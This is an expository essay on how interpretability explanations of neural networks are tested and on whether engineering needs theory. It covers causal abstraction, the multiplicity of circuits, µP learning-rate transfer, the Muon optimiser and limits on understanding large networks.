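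*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing a tool's results on a trained network with its results on a network that has the same architecture but random weights. Suppose a probe for sentiment is right 85% of the time on the trained network and 75% on the random one, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe beats guessing by 35 percentage points on the trained network, but only 10 of those could be due to training. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to find where a result arises, or test a half-trained copy to find when. For probes, the comparison with random networks eliminated some false discoveries and made many other apparent effects much smaller.

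The clock explanation of modular addition does well when the trained network is compared with an untrained one, because the five key frequencies could produce good answers only after much training. The prime theory does well too, because an untrained network has hardly any prime weights. The comparison can therefore show that an explanation depends on training, but not that the explanation is true.

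### Changing the parts

The prime theory fails when someone deliberately changes the weights. The weights of the small network that computes |*x* − *y*| are all 1 or −1, so none is prime. Doubling the weights into unit A and halving the weight out of it creates a prime, 2, but leaves every output the same. The number of primes can therefore change without affecting the network's performance.

Explanations that describe an algorithm call for more specific interventions, and the theory of causal abstraction specifies exactly what results those should produce if the explanation is correct. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The puzzle presents two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects are the same within both pairs or different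 within both pairs. For a square and a circle next to a cup and a spoon, the answer is yes, because the objects differ within each pair.

One algorithm for the puzzle has three steps:

1. Is the first pair the same?
2. Is the second pair the same?
3. Do the two answers agree?

Here is a version of their network for inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer contains the hidden layer of the |*x* − *y*| network twice:

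A = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂),  B = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

C = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄),  D = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

Let *p* = A + B and *q* = C + D, so that each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing pair. The later layers compute

output = max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

An output of 0 means yes, and an output of 0.01 means no. The output is 0 if *p* and *q* are both 0 or both 1, and 0.01 if only one of them is 1.

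The proposed explanation is that A and B hold the answer to step 1, with equal values meaning "same", and that C and D do this for step 2. A test of it goes like this:

1. Run the network on 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on 1, 0, 0, 0 and record A and B, which are 1 and 0.
3. Run the first input again, but replace A and B with the recorded values. Now *p* and *q* are both 1, so the output is 0, which means yes.
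4. Make the same change in the algorithm by replacing its answer to step 1 with "different". Both answers are now "different", so they agree, and the result is yes.

The network and the algorithm give the same result after the swap. Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps on which the two agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. It is 100% here because the output depends only on *p* and *q*.

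Suppose a rival explanation is that C and D already contain the final answer. Copying their values from the second input into the first should then give the second input's answer, which is no. Instead, the copying makes *p* and *q* both 0, and the network answers yes. Both explanations fit the network's outputs on all sixteen possible inputs, so only the intervention could distinguish them.

In trained networks, an algorithm's steps rarely correspond to separate groups of units. In earlier work on a network trained to solve this puzzle, Geiger and others could not find such a match. They succeeded after rotating the space of a layer's values, so that each step corresponded to weighted sums of many units. They used gradient descent to find rotations for which the swaps gave the results that the algorithm implies.

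Many popular explanations have no parts to test in this way. A surrogate model, such as a small decision tree, only imitates a network's outputs. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, observes that surrogate models are always false of the networks they imitate, whereas scientific explanations are supposed to be true. He still thinks such a model can help people use a network successfully, and he prefers the term "understandable AI" to "explainable AI".

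An intervention can also mislead, because removing an important part of a network sometimes leaves the output unchanged when another part compensates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this among the known problems of causal methods. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that the network was not using the part.

### When several explanations pass

Even if an explanation passes every intervention test, a different one may pass too. For example, exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods always give the same result, but through different intermediate steps.

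In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list candidate explanations exhaustively, and they used two common strategies to find them. In the first, they looked for circuits that still compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates. They found 85 such circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. In the second, they started from an algorithm and searched for units that matched its steps under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms, and both could be mapped onto the network with 100% accuracy, in 159 ways altogether.

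They then repeated the search on networks of different sizes, each trained on a single logic gate:

| Units per hidden layer | Median number of explanations, circuit first | Median number, algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The search skipped many of the larger circuits, so the true counts for the circuit-first strategy are higher.

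These numbers are high partly because the circuit test is easy to pass. It shows that a group of units *could* compute XOR alone, but not whether the whole network relies on that group, and a network with spare capacity may contain many such groups. The task also provides little evidence, since two binary inputs have only four combinations. Consistent with this, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several gates at once, although the decline stopped at about four gates. On a more realistic task, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network.

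Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to control a network could likewise use any explanation that works. But someone who asks which algorithm the network runs has no answer if two incompatible ones pass. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest would settle it, since it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation because it has one more unit. They also discuss a better remedy, requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, which would rule out circuits that could do the job but that the network doesn't use.

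### When the mapping does the work

A mapping from network to algorithm can be so flexible that the test becomes too easy to pass. Geiger and colleagues give an example with the same-or-different puzzle, using a circuit that works out whether the first pair is the same and separately computes the final answer from all four inputs at once. No part of the circuit checks the second pair alone, but the result of that check can be reconstructed from the two values it does compute, because the second pair is the same exactly when those values are both true or both false. If the mapping may include this reconstruction, the circuit counts as implementing the three-step algorithm.

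Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If the mapping can be any reversible function of each layer's values, then any algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto any network that solves it. The proof makes some further assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as sentences can
- different inputs always produce different values in each layer
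- every layer can take on values that lead to any given output
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable in practice, although the second and third fail for some networks.

The experiments went beyond the theorem and included networks that could not do the task. On the same-or-different puzzle, a flexible mapping reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. The experiments also covered language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the right one. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but with a flexible mapping the algorithm matched untrained models of every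 size perfectly.

The largest model started to get the sentences right after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible mapping scored nearly perfectly throughout training, even before the first step, so its score is no evidence of what the model had learned. Rotations came close to a perfect score only once the model had finished training. Comparing trained and untrained networks would therefore have revealed the problem with the flexible mapping.

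Researchers could allow only rotations and other linear mappings, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, and some do not. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks trained to repeat sequences, which store a symbol's position in the size of a pattern and its identity in the pattern's direction. Researchers may miss such a mechanism if they allow only linear mappings, but without any restriction they can find any mechanism anywhere. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a restriction between these extremes.

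### Cases nobody has seen yet

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They also accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some mapping between the two exists, because the mapping would let someone control the network as the algorithm implies. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements in this sense explains its behavior. Researchers observe only a small sample of that behavior and usually want to know what the network will do next, including after further training.

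They compare this to a child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child does so by following the three steps, and can tell up from down, they should also be able to solve it with arrows. Failure would show that the child had learned something narrower. Similarly, a mapping that reflects how a network works should carry over to new kinds of input, but we have no reason to expect this of a contrived one.

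One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports the reply. When they trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. They agree that this kind of generalisation should be central to the method. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that contrived mappings are very hard to find in practice, but this is less convincing, because on the same-or-different puzzle such mappings were very hard to find for only one of the three algorithms Sutter and colleagues tried.

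The new cases have to differ enough from the old ones to expose an explanation that merely fits. The flexible mappings did well on unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have exposed them. An explanation that works on one source of data can fail after a distribution shift, just like a network that relies on the background. Researchers have to look for shifts that would reveal such failures. According to Geiger and colleagues, Huang and others did this in 2025 with linear mappings, and knowing where a model represented the steps of a task helped them predict whether it would also get unfamiliar variants right, such as a question about prices in another currency.

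### Virtues of a good explanation

Tests rule out some explanations but may leave several. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin *Evaluating Explanations* with such a case, in which two research groups published incompatible mechanisms for the same model. They collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, properties they regard as signs that an explanation is true. Falsifiability is one of their requirements for any mechanistic explanation. They think simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most when choosing between explanations that meet the requirements.

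An explanation can be simple because it has few parts, because its description is short, or because a short program can generate it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the right measure of simplicity for networks is still an open question. An explanation is fruitful if it gives a high probability to observations that were unavailable when it was proposed.

Being hard to vary is an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it with a score for an explanation *E*:

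log *P*(observations | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

Here *k*(*E*) is the explanation's complexity. *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it raises the score. If we measure complexity in bits and take the logarithm to base 2, a change that adds ten bits raises the score only if it makes the observations more than 1,024 times as probable. A theory that someone can easily adjust after each failure does badly by this standard.

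Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply their criteria to the full calculation of a network's output. The table gives their verdicts next to the results of applying the same criteria to the clock explanation of the modular-addition network:

| Virtue | Full calculation | Clock explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiable | Yes | Yes. It implies that removing a key frequency will harm the answers, and it did |
| Simple | No. It compresses nothing | Yes. Five frequencies and a cosine formula cover 12,769 pairs |
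| Hard to vary | No. Small changes to a single weight usually make little difference | Mostly. The network needs all five frequencies, but one step is in dispute |
| Fruitful | No. It predicts nothing new | Partly. Similar networks also use waves, but perhaps not the clock step |

The set of frequencies is hard to vary, whether by removing one or adding one. Leaving one out makes the explanation fit much worse. Adding a sixth would take nearly six bits to specify which of the remaining 51 it is, and would improve the fit little, since removing the other frequencies did not raise the loss. The step that combines the waves is easier to vary. Multiplying the Clock formula by one extra factor turns it into the Pizza formula, which fits some networks much better. The criteria therefore support the choice of frequencies more strongly than the formula for combining the waves, which matches what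 researchers now agree and disagree about.

Virtues such as simplicity can suggest that an explanation is true, but they don't guarantee it. How simple something seems can depend on the description a researcher happens to try. For example, multiplication modulo 113 looked complicated until someone listed the numbers in a different order. A large network might also do something that has no simple description, and then a preference for simplicity would favour a false explanation.

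### Predictions that could fail

Known results are easy to fit, as the prime theory, thousands of circuits for XOR, and a flexible mapping onto an untrained model all show. Predicting new results correctly is harder, especially where rival explanations disagree. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend that researchers register their predictions before an experiment, so that they can't adjust a theory to fit the outcome and then present the outcome as a success.

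For example, the work on waves in addition networks implied that a trained network should still work if its units squared their sums but not if they cubed them, and both predictions were correct. We would have no reason to expect this pattern if the network had merely memorised its answers.

This gives prediction a different role from that of a test score. Correctly forecasting how a network will respond to an unfamiliar intervention is evidence that somebody understands the network, though not conclusive evidence, because a theory can forecast well without explaining anything, as Ptolemy's astronomy did. If someone says that a network recognises cows by their shape but cannot say how it will label a cow on sand, there is little reason to believe the explanation.

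## Does engineering need to know why its methods work?

Engineers often adopt a method long before anyone has tested the explanation that came with it. In December 2017, prominent researchers argued in public about whether this is a problem. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an older paper that had remained influential. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field used more and more tricks that work well in practice but that people understand very poorly. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called the word insulting and the charge wrong.

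### The alchemy dispute

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, agreed that understanding is good but denied that invention should wait for it. He wrote that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, and his examples included the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane and the computer. He also argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

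LeCun also thought that demanding theory first had already done harm. Nobody could prove that training a neural network would converge on a good solution, so even though networks often worked well, researchers dropped them for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

Part of his reply missed what Rahimi and Recht wanted. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, not more mathematics. They wanted controlled experiments like a physicist's instead of "trying things until they work", and they did not want anyone to invent less. They used "alchemy" to mean a way of working that produces practical results, not as an insult.

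One of the talk's examples shows what such experiments can find. A change in how a program rounded numbers had ruined a training run, which seemed to show that gradient descent is fragile. A colleague later traced the failure to a setting of the Adam algorithm that the program had rounded from 0.999 to 1, causing a division by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was an ordinary software bug, but they stood by two other examples, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to very different solutions. They also pointed out that people adjust their networks until gradient descent can fit them, so an algorithm that fits the training data faster may do worse on new data. If so, gradient descent works well partly because engineers have discarded the networks on which it failed.

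### Engines and aircraft

The steam engine and the aeroplane support LeCun's view of history better than radio and the computer do. Radio did come before information theory, as he says, but Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the 1880s while testing James Clerk Maxwell's theory, which had predicted them. Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Nguyen takes the opposite view to LeCun, that reliable technology has typically grown out of theory and that AI is unusual in not doing so.

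Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712. James Watt patented his great improvement, a separate condenser, in 1769, after experiments on a model engine had shown him that most of the steam went into reheating a cylinder that every stroke cooled down. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work an engine can get out of heat only in 1824. In its modern form, his result is

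greatest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K) can turn at most 16% of its heat into work, however well it is built. With steam at 600 °C (873 K), the limit rises to 64%. Watt could measure how much coal an engine burned, but he had no way to calculate how much better any engine could be. Later engineers did, and Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s. Carnot himself still believed that heat was an indestructible fluid, so a useful result can survive the failure of the picture behind it.

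The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without a theory for calculating a wing's lift. Their early gliders had lifted less than the published tables implied, so they built a wind tunnel, measured more than a hundred model wings and designed their aircraft from the results. Ludwig Prandtl's theory of the whole wing, published in 1918, implies that for a well-shaped wing with a given area, speed and lift, doubling the ratio of length to breadth halves the drag that comes from producing lift. Designers could then compare wings without building them. Simon and colleagues add that the theories explained more than the machines that prompted them, since thermodynamics applies to far more than engines and aerodynamics helped people understand how birds fly.

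LeCun is right about the order of events in both cases. But Watt and the Wrights had careful measurements, which is close to what Rahimi and Recht were asking for, and engineers later used theory to find limits and designs that they would have struggled to find by trial and error. Cryptography went through a similar change. Windows on Theory compares the field before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. Diffie and Hellman showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Improving older ciphers would not have made this possible.

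### A method that outlived its explanation

Batch normalisation, a deep learning method introduced in 2015, also worked without a correct theory. It subtracts the mean from the sums that a unit computes for a batch of examples, then divides by their standard deviation. Sums of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The network then learns a suitable scale and offset for them. This often makes training much faster and more stable.

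Batch normalisation's inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". As one layer learns, the values it passes on change, so the next layer has to keep adjusting to new inputs. Normalisation was supposed to limit those changes. Lipton and Steinhardt complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that the key terms were too vague to establish whether the explanation was true.

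In 2018 other researchers tested a precise version of the idea that batch normalisation works by keeping each layer's inputs stable. After the normalisation, they added random noise whose mean and spread changed at every step, so the inputs to later layers kept shifting. The networks still trained about as well as with ordinary batch normalisation. They concluded that stable inputs have little to do with the method's success, and that it works mainly by making the loss smoother, so that the gradient at one point is a better guide to the loss a step away.

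None of this gave anyone a reason to stop using batch normalisation, which is perhaps the best evidence that engineers can manage without understanding why a method works. Rahimi had meant to praise the method in his talk, but he panicked on stage and left the sentence out. The false explanation did little harm to people who only wanted to use the method as it was, but it would have misled anyone trying to improve the method into making the inputs to each layer more stable.

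Simon and colleagues credit much of the past decade's progress to researchers organising their work around shared benchmarks. In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) lists the image classifier AlexNet and the language model GPT-3 among the products of benchmark-driven engineering. Nguyen adds that successful results in AI usually come from trying changes to a reproducible baseline, and seldom from confirming a prediction made beforehand.

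### How to set a learning rate without trying it

Engineers can rely on trial and error only if they can afford repeated trials. Watt could build another engine, but a company may be able to train its largest model only once. It has to choose the learning rate beforehand, and the best rate for a small model can be badly wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that in a simple image network with the usual settings, the best rate changed about tenfold as the hidden layers grew from 256 to 8,192 units.

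Their remedy was the maximal update parameterisation, or µP, which came from the theory of infinitely wide networks. It is a set of rules for scaling the initial weights and learning rates with a network's width, so that a training step changes the values in each layer by about the same amount at any width.

The rule for hidden layers follows from a short calculation. Each unit adds up one term for every unit in the layer before it. The Adam algorithm rescales gradients, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, however large or small its gradient is. These movements depend on the inputs, so their effects on the sum tend to add up instead of cancelling. If every input has a size of about 1, then

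change in the sum ≈ width × learning rate

With a width of 256 and a learning rate of 0.004, the sum changes by about 1. With a width of 4,096 and the same rate, it changes by about 16, which may be enough to make training fail. Dividing the rate by 16, to 0.00025, brings the change back to about 1.

Dividing every learning rate by 16 would be a mistake, though. A language model's first layer, the embedding, stores a list of numbers for each token and simply looks it up. It adds nothing across the width, so its rate should stay the same, and with a sixteenth of that rate it would hardly learn. Going from width 256 to 4,096 with Adam, the rules are:

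| Layer | Size of the initial weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Same | Same |
| Hidden | Divide by 4 | Divide by 16 |
| Output | Divide by 16 | Divide by 16 |

The initial hidden weights shrink only by 4, the square root of 16, because they are random and their effects partly cancel.

Yang and colleagues explain why the best learning rate then stays nearly the same with a simpler problem. Suppose someone adds up *n* random numbers, each about 1 in size and as often negative as positive, and wants to multiply the sum by a constant *c* so that the result is typically about 1. The best *c* is 0.1 for a hundred numbers and 0.01 for ten thousand. But if they write *c* as α/√*n*, the best α is 1 in both cases, so they can find it with the smaller set. Similarly, µP splits a learning rate into a part that depends on the width in a known way and a part that engineers can tune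 on a small model. As the width grows, the curve of final loss against the tuned part approaches a fixed shape, so its lowest point hardly moves.

Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The tuning took 7% as much computing as the main run. Overall, the resulting model beat the published GPT-3 of that size and was comparable to one with twice as many parameters. The comparison was imperfect because they trained their model with greater numerical precision, and the baseline they retrained mistakenly used a different form of attention. Their test on BERT-large, an older language model, is easier to interpret. Settings tuned on a small model with µP gave a test loss of 1.683, against 1.731 for well-tuned published settings, while copying settings from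 a small model without µP made training diverge.

These rules are still in use. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Korean company Kakao chose the learning rate for a model that uses 17 billion of its 155 billion parameters for each token. Kakao's researchers first checked that the best rate stayed the same as they made a small model up to eight times wider. µP does not cover the length of training, so they measured how the best rate changed with the number of tokens and extended the trend to 10 trillion. The small runs used to find that trend took about 1% as much computing as the final run. Searching over model sizes as well would have added nearly four times as much computing as those small runs took. The final run was stable, but this does not prove that the rate was the best possible, which would have taken several full runs to check.

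Critics of learning mechanics doubt that engineers needed the theory to find such rules, and the calculation for hidden layers is simple enough to support them. But as Yang and colleagues note, people had always guessed the settings of large models from small ones, with inconsistent results.

### A good rule with doubtful reasons

The theory behind µP does not fully explain its success. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) states that the derivation of µP assumes the width goes to infinity while the number of training steps and the amount of data stay fixed. In practice, the number of training steps is far larger than the width, and engineers use more data for larger models.

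Kalra and Barkeshli identified four differences between µP and the usual settings for a language model trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and tried all 16 combinations. The embedding's learning rate accounted for nearly all of µP's benefit. Raising that rate alone made the usual settings work about as well as µP, and lowering it in µP brought back the instabilities of the usual settings.

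The factor of 16 also depends on how strongly the effects of the weight changes add up. If they cancelled as random numbers do, the right factor would be 4. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that keep their internal vectors at a fixed length, and its measurements fall halfway between these two cases. The learning rate then scales as the width to the power −3/4, so an engineer should divide it by 8. The researchers chose this exponent because it fitted their measurements and kept the best rate before scaling the same across widths.

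A rule without any such theory can even do better. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the best learning rate:

rate ∝ (parameters)^−0.22 × (tokens)^−0.35

Doubling the data multiplies the best learning rate by about 0.78, and doubling the model size multiplies it by about 0.86. They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the formula led to better scores on tests of knowledge than an extended version of µP. They also found that using separate learning rates for the embedding and other parts gave no real improvement, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result. The two groups used different kinds of model, but nobody has shown whether that explains the disagreement.

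Yang and colleagues also raised the puzzle of why the best settings converge so much sooner than the loss as width grows. The small model must be wide enough for its best settings to match those of the large one, yet it must still perform much worse, or nobody would need the large one. Part of the answer is that the loss is nearly flat around the best learning rate, so halving the error in the rate cuts the extra loss it causes to about a quarter. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) defines fast transfer by comparing how quickly this extra loss and the loss itself converge with width. Simon and colleagues cite this and related work as evidence that a few statistics of the network stabilise early and roughly determine the best settings, but they regard the question as still open.

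### A better optimiser

Muon, a 2024 alternative to Adam, is a second case in which theory has been useful. The weights between two layers form a matrix, which turns one layer's values into the next layer's sums. Adam sets the step for each weight separately, while Muon adjusts the step based on its effect on the whole matrix. A typical step might change the response to one pattern of inputs a hundred times as much as the response to another, and Muon rescales the step so that the changes are about equal. The reasoning resembles that behind µP, because both methods control how much a step changes a layer's outputs rather than how far each weight moves.

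According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model trained with Muon reaches the same loss as one trained with AdamW in about half the steps, and the makers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 both adopted it. In 2025 another group used it to train a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that Muon merely matched AdamW in fine-tuning an existing public model, so the advantage does not carry over to every stage of training.

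Theory helped people find the optimiser Muon, but engineers adopted it because of its results. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a Portuguese language model, reports a trial on about 25 billion tokens in which Muon trained more smoothly and predicted text better than AdamW alone. The model's developers chose Muon because of this trial and what they call "anecdotal evidence" from larger projects. Simon and colleagues list Muon among the optimisers that theory motivated, and also mention theory-based methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. Yet they say it remains fundamentally unclear why Adam and Muon beat simpler methods on language models.

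### Rules that hold in new conditions

Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of rigour: conceptual rigour means being clear about terms, epistemic rigour means testing claims to knowledge, and operational rigour means making systems perform reliably in use. He argues that modern deep learning has advanced mainly through operational rigour, which helps explain why it has progressed quickly and why uncertainties persist. Unlike Newton's law of gravity, the empirical regularities found in deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings.

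Diaz-Rodriguez wants researchers to judge work by its ideas instead of by benchmark scores or theorems. An idea here is a claim about how a system works and where the claim applies. He wants researchers to derive a pattern they would expect to see in real models if the idea is right, called a signature, and then design an experiment to look for it. He argues that this would also help researchers with little computing power, because a small experiment can settle a point about a mechanism.

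*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) is close to what he has in mind. The idea behind µP is that the effects of new weight changes add up across the width, while those of the existing weights partly cancel. If so, a step of a given relative size should have four times as much effect in a layer 16 times wider. When Kosson and colleagues measured this in language model training, it was true only briefly at the start. Soon the effect was about the same at both widths they compared, so the wider network needed steps of the same relative size rather than a quarter of the size.

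Weight decay turned out to provide them. In AdamW, the size of a step relative to the weights eventually settles at a level proportional to

√(learning rate × weight decay)

If an engineer divides the learning rate by 16 and leaves the weight decay alone, relative steps become four times smaller, as the theory behind µP requires. If they also multiply the weight decay by 16, relative steps stay the same. Several groups had already found by experiment that multiplying the weight decay works better, even though it eventually cancels µP's adjustment. Kosson and colleagues concluded that µP mostly acts as a warm-up, a period of smaller steps at the start of training, and largely reproduced its benefit with a stronger warm-up schedule.

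Engineers can therefore manage without a full explanation, but when full-size trials are too expensive, they need rules that hold in conditions they have not tested. Such a rule may come from a theory, as µP did, or from a fitted formula like that of Zhou and colleagues. An explanation becomes useful when conditions change again and engineers must decide which parts of the rule to keep. Anyone who trusted the original theory of µP would have left the weight decay unchanged, and their learning rates would have transferred badly on long runs. Engineers found the right setting by trial, but this gave them no reason to suspect that a longer warm-up could have much the same effect.

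## Is an understanding of large networks out of reach?

An explanation of a large network could help engineers when conditions change, but it may be impossible to obtain. Some sceptical arguments count only against a full explanation, which would account for everything a network does, while others also count against partial understanding. Knowing that a network recognises cows by the grass, for example, leaves out almost everything else about the network but is enough to predict its failure at the zoo.

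### A description too long to grasp

A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training, the network's knowledge is spread over millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that people understand the code but may never understand the weights. They think understanding requires a compact description, which a network with broad abilities may not have.

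Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for Go, despite a long tradition of instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good Go as heavy-tailed, meaning that however many rules a player learns, the rest still matter a great deal. For example, if there were a million rules and the *k*th best were worth 1/*k* as much as the best, the top ten would provide about 20% of the total value and the top thousand would provide 52%.

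Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of what a network learns comes from the world, and that much of the world is a collection of peculiarities. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns carry them, and one in a famous song is red. No principle implies these facts, so a description that included them would have to list them, and people know roughly 30,000 kinds of object. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers also could not readily shrink a network trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, that is 400 kilobytes, about as much as a 200-page book. People can read a book of that length, but they would learn nothing from 100,000 unexplained numbers.

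Some evidence suggests that such an understanding may be possible. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, notes that when a network groks, it usually becomes simpler inside by measures such as description length. The addition network did this when it replaced memorised answers with a few waves. But a network may not be able to simplify facts about balloons this way, because they don't follow a short rule as addition does.

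If Lillicrap and Kording are right about the world, I think the argument rules out a full explanation of a network with broad knowledge. Their standard is demanding, because a useful description would have to let people write such a network without training it. Partial understanding requires much less, and they grant that a simplified model of how the brain controls eye movements could help predict those movements. Cagnetta and colleagues used two numbers that describe a text to predict how fast a language model's loss falls with more data, although the text contains countless separate facts.

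Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that nobody can interpret a network as such, only "at a given scale of precision". Monitoring a network may require a less precise explanation than guaranteeing its behaviour. The heavy tail matters most for guarantees, because a description of a network's thousand most important habits could be accurate and still omit the one behind a rare but fatal mistake.

Lillicrap and Kording may also be too optimistic about the code, because code can be short and easy to read but still have consequences that nobody understands. For example, people can read the lines that define gradient descent, but nobody has been able to work out from them why sharpness rises during the training of realistic networks.

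### A search too hard to finish

Even if a network has a short explanation, finding it might take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this possibility mathematically for networks made of fully connected layers, which transformers also contain. It defines a circuit as a subset of a network's units and calls a circuit sufficient if it produces the network's output when run alone.

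In the six-weight network that computes |*x* − *y*|, unit A is a sufficient circuit for the inputs 5 and 2, because unit B outputs 0. For the inputs 2 and 5, the sufficient circuit is B instead. A circuit that works for every input needs both units. Someone who tested A only on pairs where *x* is larger would wrongly conclude that B does nothing.

The obvious way to find the smallest sufficient circuit is to try every subset. A network with 100 hidden units has 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. At a billion tests per second, that would take some 40 trillion years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no clever method avoids this kind of difficulty in all cases. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless a central conjecture of computer science (P ≠ NP) is false. These are some of their results:

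| What to find | For one known input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | Complete for a class thought to be harder |
| A few units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few units that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Units that respond to one set of inputs but not another | Fast | Open |
| A sufficient circuit with one unit known to be essential to it | Fast | Open |

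The hard searches remain hard in general, even when the network is shallow or an approximate answer is enough. For example, no fast method can always find a sufficient circuit whose size is within a fixed number of units of the smallest.

The last search in the table is fast for one input because it can start with the whole network and remove units one at a time until the output changes. The last unit removed is essential to the circuit that was left just before its removal. With 100 units, this takes at most 100 removals, provided that removing all of them would change the output. But the circuit may still contain many units that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues observe that a popular method of automated circuit discovery works in much the same way, and suggest that this is why it finds interesting circuits that are often too large or fail on other inputs.

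A hardness proof concerns the worst case, and the networks people actually train may be much easier to understand. Training is also hard in the worst case, yet engineers train networks every day. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden units can fit a given set of examples. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, showed that training two-layer networks is NP-hard even when each input is only two numbers. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that Blum and Rivest's theorem does not make every practical case hard.

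The comparison is only partly reassuring. An engineer can use a test set to check whether training went well, but a circuit that passes on the tested inputs may fail on others, and nobody can test every input to a language model. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, since current methods often identify different circuits as the right one.

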